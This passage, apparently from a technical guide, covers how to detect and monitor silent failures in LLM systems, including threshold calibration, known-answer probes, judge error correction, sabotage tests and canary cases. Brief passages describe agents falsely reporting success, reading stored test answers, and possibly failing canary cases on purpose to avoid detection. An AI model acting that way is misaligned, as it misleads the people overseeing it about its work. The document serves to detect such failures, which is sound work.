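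The score for a correct excerpt is its length divided by the length of the reference. A 16-token excerpt therefore scores 0.80 against a 20-token clause but only 0.40 against a 40-token one, so a rule that works on short clauses starts to fail when the contracts become wordier. A quotation that copies the whole 40-token clause but drops the word "not" scores 0.975. Dividing the shared tokens by the length of the quotation would give the excerpt a perfect score, but it would do the same for any single word from the clause, so the team would have to tune another threshold for minimum length.

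### Parsing by position

One of Wu's jobs read a model's output in groups of three lines. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator in place of the title.

That mistake was visible, but with numbers it might not be. Suppose the invented company's judge returns three scores for each conversation, one per line, and omits the clarity score for the first conversation:

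| Conversation | Intended scores (accuracy, clarity, tone) | Scores the parser records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, missing |

Every recorded score is in the valid range. The inaccurate answer in conversation 2 now has the top score for accuracy, and conversation 1 has a poor score for tone that the judge never gave. The only sign of an error is one missing value at the end, which a default value could fill without warning.

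If each line starts with a label, such as "accuracy: 5", omitting a line loses only that line's value. Wu made this a rule for all parsers and wrote a scanner that searches the code for violations. Ordinary tests may miss such faults if they share the programmer's assumption. In another of Wu's incidents, 12 tests passed using a heading format that the production code never generated, and users received three message windows instead of four.

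### One request, two decisions

A system can receive the same request in different formats. Pandey describes a service that decided whether a user could access a resource. Its web interface sent the model a question in ordinary language with some background text, while its API sent structured fields, and the model gave different decisions on the same underlying request. Each channel performed acceptably when engineers looked at it alone, and they found the problem only by sending matched requests through both and replaying old ones. This failure is not one of the four that Pandey simulated.

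Pandey proposes multiplying the agreement rate (the share of matched pairs that get the same decision) by the average similarity of the paired requests' embeddings. This makes the score harder to interpret. If every pair gets the same decision but the average similarity is 0.6, the score is 0.6, which looks like a fault even though an English sentence and a set of database fields may well be that dissimilar. The plain agreement rate is more useful, although two matching decisions can both be wrong. Pandey blames the inconsistency partly on the lack of a step that converts all requests to one format before they reach the model.

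### Replacing rules with models

Many engineers would expect these problems to disappear as models take over from hand-made rules, because a model can respond to meaning where a rule only matches form. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They trained a small model, with 210 million parameters, on about a million labelled examples to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference:

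| Questions | Correct verdicts, fixed pattern | Correct verdicts, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Reading | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The small model did almost as well on answers from models whose outputs the researchers had left out of its training data. It produces a probability and the code accepts anything above 0.5, so it still has a threshold, but accuracy barely changed across a wide range of thresholds.

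Using the small model only when the pattern found nothing helped much less, raising accuracy on reading questions from 73.0% to 75.2%. Most errors on those questions occurred after the pattern had found an answer, so they never triggered the fallback.

A learned judge can also introduce a threshold that works worse than the rule it replaces. JudgeLM, a family of models trained as judges, rates answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating above 5 as correct. With that cut-off, the largest JudgeLM gave the right verdict on 44.3% of answers to grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 94.4% for the fixed pattern. The errors could come from the cut-off or from the judge itself.

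In other cases the threshold is set by the wording of a prompt rather than by a number. One of Wahi's judges had to decide whether an agent's explanation for objecting to a revenue target in a services agreement was equivalent to a reviewer's. The agent explained that the contractor could not control revenue, and the reviewer explained that such a target belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. An engineer can lower an overlap threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 and check which verdicts change before releasing it. Rewording "equivalent" in a prompt also requires a new test, but its effect is much harder to predict.

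The hidden threshold can also vary with the data. Katzy and colleagues translated their instructions into each language, but the judges' standards still differed between languages. In English, the judges tended to give lower ratings than human experts. In the other languages, the comments they approved were more likely to be wrong.

Larger models generally followed the answer format better, but Llama-3 70B's results in mathematics show that this is not always true. The strongest current models probably make fewer formatting mistakes than any of the 36 in that study. This would not help when the matching code rejects a correct answer or when a valid reply is empty.

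### Recalibrating by segment

To recalibrate, a team first divides the data into segments that might behave differently, such as document types, languages and entry points, and labels a sample from each. For a threshold that splits documents by topic, *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) recommends 20 to 50 representative documents and at least two annotators, whose agreement must be well above chance. The team then picks the threshold with the highest F1 score on the sample and repeats the process for any sub-domain with a different vocabulary.

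Plotting the scores of relevant and irrelevant items for each segment shows which repair is possible. If the score that separates the two groups differs between segments, as with the HR policies and the manuals, each segment needs its own cut-off. If the groups' scores overlap heavily, as they did for Holdcroft and colleagues' logical questions, the system needs a different signal to tell them apart. An average over all segments could hide both problems, especially if few questions concern the manuals.

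Fifty labels are enough to detect that the system rejects nearly every chunk from the manuals, but too few to tell whether a cut-off of 0.54 is better than 0.55. If a cut-off accepts 45 of 50 relevant chunks, the estimated acceptance rate is 90% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s. The team should also check the chosen value on examples it did not use for tuning. *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (2026) found that thresholds transferred imperfectly to such examples even in a controlled setting.

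Models trained on one domain can sometimes be adapted to another with little new data. *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (2026) trained models to predict how well a retrieval system would perform with given settings. Their predictions remained partly valid in a new domain, and for some pairs of domains, 10% of the new domain's data, as few as 65 experiments, restored full accuracy. Thresholds may also be set without labels if another reliable check exists. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets each embedding model's cut-off as high as possible without excluding any pair of functions that passes four separate compatibility checks.

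Where nobody has calibrated a threshold, the system can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or passes the question to a person. On the logical questions, Holdcroft and colleagues' system was right 63.5% of the time when it answered everything, 68.8% when it answered only the half with the largest gap between the first and last scores, and 74.1% when it answered only the top tenth. Refusing half of all questions to gain five percentage points makes sense only if wrong answers do serious harm. The invented company has a less drastic option for its equipment manuals. Until someone has labelled a sample, the assistant can show technicians the closest passages and warn that they may not be relevant, instead of claiming that no guidance exists.

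## How to monitor for silent failures and test the monitors

A team recalibrates a threshold only once it knows the threshold is failing. Latency, error rate and uptime rarely reveal this, so the team needs measurements that change when outputs are wrong. Each of the methods below detects some silent failures and misses others, and the monitors can also fail silently.

### Known-answer probes

A known-answer probe is a fixed question whose correct answer the team already knows. A scheduled script sends the question through the live system and compares the response with that answer. At the invented company, one probe could be "How much may a traveller spend on meals?", and the script would raise an alarm if the response didn't contain €55.

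The expected answer must come from outside the pipeline. If an engineer copies €45 from the document store, the probe will pass every night as long as the old policy stays there. A safer probe reads the current figure from the finance system each time it runs.

A probe can also test retrieval alone, by checking whether the right chunk is among the k chunks the database returns. This needs no language model, so it costs very little. If the retrieval probe passes and the full probe fails, the fault probably lies after the search. Nightly retrieval probes would probably have shortened the 11-day decline that Paul and Nandy describe, because the decline began with an index rebuild.

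*PRISM* (2026) applies the idea to companies' chatbots. After a prompt goes live, the system reruns all its tests every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system drafts a repaired prompt for an operator to review. It can detect a change in the model's behaviour within 24 hours if one of its tests covers the change.

A company that rents its model from a provider may not be told every time the model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent tiny fixed requests every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded the probabilities the models gave to the next token. In just over four months it found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while Fireworks's 14 endpoints each changed at a rate of about 2.2 times a year. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared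 with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions. This kind of probe shows that a model has changed, but a team needs other tests to find out whether the model's answers have got worse.

Approximate search can be tested by comparing its results with those of an exhaustive search. The database company turbopuffer does this for 1% of live queries (Gallant, 2024, *Continuous recall measurement*). It measures recall@10, the share of the ten returned results that the exhaustive search also places in its top ten, and aims for 90–95%. A candidate list that is too short would lower recall. But both searches use the same embeddings, so recall can be perfect even when the embeddings come from the wrong model or the documents are out of date.

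Because models' outputs vary, some probes fail even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the company runs 50 probes a night and each has a 5% chance of failing in a working system. An alarm for any single failure would go off on 92% of nights. Now suppose a fault raises the failure rate to 15%:

| Failures needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of detecting the fault on the first night |
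|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 nights | 95% |
| 6 | 26 nights | 78% |
| 8 | 10 months | 48% |

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to notice a shift quickly while limiting false alarms. Requiring eight failures before raising an alarm is a good compromise here, since it still detects the fault after about two nights on average. The figures assume that probes fail independently.

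Probes can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so 50 independent probes would have had a 33% chance of encountering it at least once, and the model might still have answered correctly. In its account of the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

When a team updates a system, it can send the same requests to the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference:

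D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose a team compares two versions on 200 requests, and the new version answers 12 that the old one passed to a person. If nothing else changes, D is 6% and an engineer knows which 12 to read. If an answer changes from €55 to €45, D stays at zero because the outcome type is the same, so the team must also score correctness. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set that differs from past data.

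### Distribution checks

A distribution check compares statistics about live outputs with their usual values, so it works without known correct answers. Some of the most useful statistics count events that the code already handles, such as parse failures, default values, fallbacks and empty replies. When the optimiser in Wahi's system emptied the judge's prompt, the parser replaced every rating with a 3. A distribution check would have shown the share of substituted ratings jump to 100% and the spread of the ratings drop to zero.

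Other statistics describe the text itself. A sudden drop in length can mean that inputs are arriving cut off, and a shift in similarity scores can mean that someone changed the embedding model. After a bug put Thai and Chinese characters into answers to English questions, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

In the simulated distribution collapse, Pandey held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 while the number of different categories in each weekly window of 100 outputs fell from 20 to 3. The diversity score, which is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs, therefore fell more than sixfold.

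A second measure, normalised entropy, reacted much less:

H = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of outputs in category k, and K is the number of categories. H is 1 if all categories are equally common and 0 if every output falls in one. In the fourth week, only 8 of the 20 categories remained, but H was 0.973, slightly higher than in the first week.

The published values are consistent with a K that counts only the categories still in use, so that eight equally common categories give H = 1, just as 20 do. With K fixed at 20, eight equally common categories give log 8 / log 20 ≈ 0.69. In the final week, when one of the three remaining categories had a weight of 60%, the fixed K would give an H of about 0.32 instead of the published 0.867. A team that monitors entropy should therefore keep K fixed.

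Pandey also reports that, in production, entropy falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does. The paper gives no production data for this, and the simulation can't test it because accuracy hardly changes.

Distribution checks detect changes, so they miss faults that leave the outputs unchanged. When the invented company raised its meal allowance, the assistant kept giving the old answer, and no statistic about its outputs changed. Harmless changes can also set off alarms, such as a rush of travel questions caused by a conference.

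An overall average can hide a fault that affects one group of users. The three changes that made Claude Code worse each affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the degradation at first looked broad and inconsistent to Anthropic. Separate statistics for each software version, entry point or document type can reveal such faults.

### Cross-signal checks

Some failures appear only when a team compares two sources of information that each look normal.

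**Latency and decision quality.** Pandey's decision service skipped steps when it was busy. Engineers found the problem by comparing response times with how often users accepted or overrode its decisions. Different teams often keep these data on separate dashboards. A correlation can also mislead, because busy hours may bring different kinds of requests. A more direct test is to rerun a sample of the rushed decisions without a time limit and count how many change.

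**Claimed actions and system state.** The harness can count false successes directly by looking up every claim number the assistant reports and recording which ones are missing from the expense system. For messages without a claim number, a text classifier trained on the company's own runs can flag transcripts for a person to read.

One of Wu's jobs never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and a job that never runs produces no error messages. Wu's system now compares its list of planned jobs with the actual schedule. At first, this audit also corrected any differences, but a bug made it create the same duplicate entry three times. Wu concluded that an audit should never change the system it checks.

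**Explanations and behaviour.** Pandey simulated a risk model whose explanations named geography as the main factor. Removing the geography data changed the prediction by less than 4%, while removing transaction speed changed it by 45.1%. Accuracy was the same whichever explanation accompanied the decision, so only removing the data exposed the false one. A team could test a retrieval system similarly by removing the chunk an answer cites and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on something else, although another chunk could contain the same fact.

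### How many outputs a person has to read

The checks so far look for failures that somebody anticipated, but a person reading outputs can notice other kinds too. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) call manually reviewing transcripts to classify their failures the most important activity in evaluation. This is a judgement based on practitioners' advice, but it fits Wu's experience. During the weekly half hour of reading, Wu does no coding and looks at unnecessary alerts, late messages, how informative the outputs are and how good the answers are.

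Suppose a share p of outputs are failures, and someone reads n outputs chosen at random. The probability that none of them is a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one, n must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the person must read 299 outputs. When p is small, 3 / p is a good approximation.

| Share of outputs that fail | Outputs to read |
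|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak. Reviewers would have needed larger samples than the table gives, because many of the misrouted requests still got good answers.

Checking 299 outputs at two minutes each takes about ten hours. Half an hour covers 15 outputs, which gives a 14% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of them. Wu probably catches more in half an hour because the assistant has a single user, and a fault in a scheduled digest often affects every issue.

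The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the sample must double to 598. A reviewer who doesn't know that the allowance has changed will accept €45 every time, however large the sample. Reviewers therefore need access to the current figures as well as the conversations.

Reviewers can find more failures by starting with suspicious outputs, such as refusals or answers based on partial data. They should still read some outputs at random, since only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate.

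Wu also has a language model criticise the previous day's outputs. The model found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code. One of those bugs gave it an incomplete sample, so it reported a truncation that had never happened.

### Correcting the judge's failure rate

A judge can read every conversation, but the share it flags is usually different from the share that failed. Let f be the share of conversations it flags and π the share that really failed. Its sensitivity s is the share of failures that it flags, and its specificity c is the share of good conversations that it passes. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and good conversations that it wrongly flags:

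f = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the true failure rate:

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. Suppose the judge flags 8% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then 0.03 / 0.55 ≈ 5.5%. For 1,000 conversations, the expected numbers are:

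| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| Good | 47 | 898 | 945 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 41% of the flags are right, and the judge misses 22 of the 55 failures. The flags are still useful for choosing which conversations to read, because a flagged conversation is about 7.5 times as likely to be a failure as one picked at random.

The company has to estimate sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) from a calibration sample of conversations that people have labelled. Small errors in c matter a lot. The true failure rate is 1.9% if the specificity is really 0.93, and 8.8% if it is 0.97. Errors in s matter less here. A sensitivity of 0.5 gives a rate of 6.7%, and 0.7 gives 4.6%. If the calculated failure rate is negative, at least one of the inputs is wrong, which can happen by chance in a small sample.

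Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, with n judged conversations and a calibration sample of m₁ failed and m₀ good ones, it is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + π²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

With n = 1,000 and m₀ = m₁ = 100, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 13.5%, and 84% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

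If people instead labelled 200 random conversations and ignored the judge, the standard error would be only 1.6 points. Even if the company knew s and c exactly, an estimate from 1,000 judged conversations would be no more precise than one from those 200 labels. The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate or has scored many more conversations. Lee and colleagues mention an interval narrower than 10 points from about 200 calibration cases. That width is not a general guide, because the corrected accuracy in their example is exactly 0% and their method cuts the interval off at zero.

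The judge is better suited to detecting changes. If s and c stay the same, a change in the flagged share corresponds to a change in the true rate of

Δπ = Δf / (s + c − 1)

An increase from 8% to 12% therefore means the failure rate has risen by about 7 points. An error in the specificity affects this difference much less than it affects the failure rate itself.

However, s and c may change when the assistant's model does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same s and c widened that gap to 33 points. The 95% interval for the corrected difference excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked reliable.

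The judge could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, where s + c − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any calibration error. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, which was too much. Fiedler advises publishing s and c with their uncertainty and checking them separately for each model. The invented company should measure its judge again after any change of model, before interpreting a rise or fall on the chart.

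A continuous monitor can also combine human labels with automatic verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few labels with another model's predictions. In a simulation where questions became too hard for the monitored model, this triggered an alarm sooner on average.

### Breaking the system on purpose

If a monitor never raises an alarm, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. An engineer can find out which by running a sabotage test. The engineer introduces the fault that the monitor should detect, checks whether the alarm goes off, and then undoes the change.

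Wu's daily audit, which had 827 checks by the end of the study, included 67 that did nothing. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in one field of a configuration file, but these 67 had theirs in a field with a different name. For months, the program executed an empty string for each of them, which caused no error, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this when a sabotage test of a new check failed to set off the alarm.

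Sabotage tests also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. Another fault was in the audit's summary, which counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, and reported that every rule held.

The invented company could try several faults:

- It could add a false meal allowance to a test copy of the document store and see whether the probe fails.
- It could make the expense system return half of its rows and see whether the harness marks the result PARTIAL.
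- It could replace the judge's reply with an empty one and see whether the count of parse failures rises.
- It could stop the nightly evaluation and see whether anyone hears about the missing report.

Each test should continue until the alarm reaches the person who has to act. During Wu's nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second safeguard only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service worked. Wu now sends alerts about the message gateway through a route that doesn't depend on that gateway. A separate job checks that the monitoring script is still running, because that script once stopped for seven days.

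### Do-nothing baselines, canary cases and frozen test sets

A do-nothing baseline shows what score an evaluation gives to a system that does no work. For an agent, this means submitting empty replies, and researchers who tried it found that they passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. For a judge, it means giving every item the same rating. With that test, Wahi would have learned before any tuning that a constant 3 scored better than the real judge.

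A canary case is a test case that a system can't pass by doing the task as intended. For example, the reference answer in a contract test could quote a clause that isn't in the contract. An agent can't get that quotation from reading the contract, so if it passes, it may have found the stored answers, or the checker may be accepting every answer.

Wahi plants canary cases in evaluation suites, writing one per suite, and audits any run that scores 100%. It would be better to audit any run that passes the canary, because an agent that can see only some of the answers may not get a perfect score. If it can see a random half of the answers, one canary has a 50% chance of exposing the leak, and three have an 87.5% chance. An agent could also fail the canary deliberately to avoid detection, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

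A frozen test set consists of cases that nobody uses for tuning. Wahi's system warns when the score rises on the tuning cases but not on the frozen ones. Most of the frozen sets had only four to eight cases, so each case accounted for 12 to 25 percentage points of the score. Wahi compares them to a smoke alarm, which is fair. If a change lowers the true pass rate from 90% to 75%, an eight-case set will show about one more failure on average, which could easily happen by chance.

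Frozen answers can also go out of date. A test set from January would still list €45 as the correct allowance in April and would mark the right answer as wrong. Each answer therefore needs a date and someone responsible for updating it.

### How well the safeguards worked

Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the audit could have prevented them. The audit would not have fully caught any of them in advance, although it gave partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of fault. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring.

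Wu reviewed only incidents that had already escaped the audit for a time, so a figure near 0% was likely. The 87% is Wu's own assessment, and it includes cases where the new checks would block only about half of similar faults. Wu's conclusion that audits mainly prevent known faults from returning is still plausible. The record shows no recurrence in cases where Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of all the code, although the follow-up lasted weeks at most.

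Wu also simulated 16 ways of damaging the system, ten from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The safeguards stopped all 16 only after Wu added checks in response to failures in the first run.

Paul and Nandy tested safeguards by injecting faults into a system with six components:

| Safeguard | What it does | Reported reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Typed interface | Rejects data without the required fields and types | 92% |
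| Circuit breaker | Stops sending requests to a failing service | 89% |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether data passed between components makes sense | 81% |
| Output quality gate | Checks the final output before release | 73% |
| Component isolation | Limits how far a failure spreads | 64% |

The rows measure different things. The figure for typed interfaces covers failures at the boundaries between components, while the one for circuit breakers covers failures that spread. The abstract and slides give little detail on method, such as how many faults the researchers injected or how they chose them. A safeguard will look effective if it is tested mainly on faults it was designed to stop. A typed interface would accept €45 because it is a valid amount in the right currency.

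Paul and Nandy also report that systems with three or more safeguards recovered 71% faster than systems with unstructured monitoring, while a single safeguard reduced recovery time by at most 40%. As with Wu's audit, these figures come from the people who proposed the safeguards.

### Telemetry standards

Many of these checks need records that ordinary logs lack, such as which chunks a search returned. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* define common names for events, metrics, model calls and agents' steps. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added a record for evaluation results and version 1.40 added one for retrieval.

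The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development" and had no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing tools should keep the version of the conventions they already use as the default, so two tools may record the same event under different names. An upgrade could also break a monitor silently. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a dashboard that still searched for the old name would find no records and might show zero errors. Monitors should therefore raise an alarm when data is missing.

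The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it gives little guidance on what the evaluation should contain.

### The earliest signals and what they cost

For each mechanism, one measurement is likely to change before users complain:

| Mechanism | Earliest useful signal |
|---|---|
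| Outdated source document | A probe that takes its expected answer from the system of record |
| Silent default in retrieval | Retrieval probes after every change to the index or software |
| Silent default in scoring | Count of substituted values |
| Fallback or error turned into text | Share of partial results, and error messages in data fields |
| Repeated summarisation | A planted condition that disappears from the summary |
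| Self-conditioning and loops | Repeated tool calls, including attempts that the harness blocked |
| Stored outputs returning as sources | Share of retrieved chunks that the pipeline itself generated |
| Errors shared by assistant and judge | Failures that people find among outputs the judge passed |
| False success | Reported actions with no matching record |
| Tuning against the judge | A rising judge score without a rise on frozen cases or in human ratings |
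| Domain shift | Rejections and parse failures for each type of data |

**Alert fatigue** grows with the number of charts. If the company tracks five statistics for each of 40 document types, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, staff will receive an average of two false alarms a day and will probably start to ignore alerts. The company could reduce this by sending most of these signals to a weekly report and reserving immediate alerts for failed probes and missing records.

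Running tests also costs money. In one tuning run on 100 contracts, Wahi's system used about 45 million tokens to run the evaluation, compared with about 15,000 to diagnose faults and to write and review a new prompt. Simple checks in code cost almost nothing, so they should run first and as often as possible.

**Privacy** limits what anyone can inspect. In Anthropic's investigation, it particularly limited access to conversations that users had not reported. Staff at the invented company may mention illness or a dispute with a manager when they ask about leave. The company can count fallbacks and parse failures without inspecting that text. When people review samples, it can remove names, restrict access and delete the samples afterwards, but removing details may also remove the evidence that an answer was wrong.

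**Reviewer time** is likely to be the tightest limit. Ten hours of reading gives a good chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of conversations, but each review has to include new conversations because a fault may have appeared since the last review. A company that can spare only an hour a week could read 30 random conversations. It would probably find a failure affecting 10% of answers within a week, but a failure affecting 1% could take more than two months to find.
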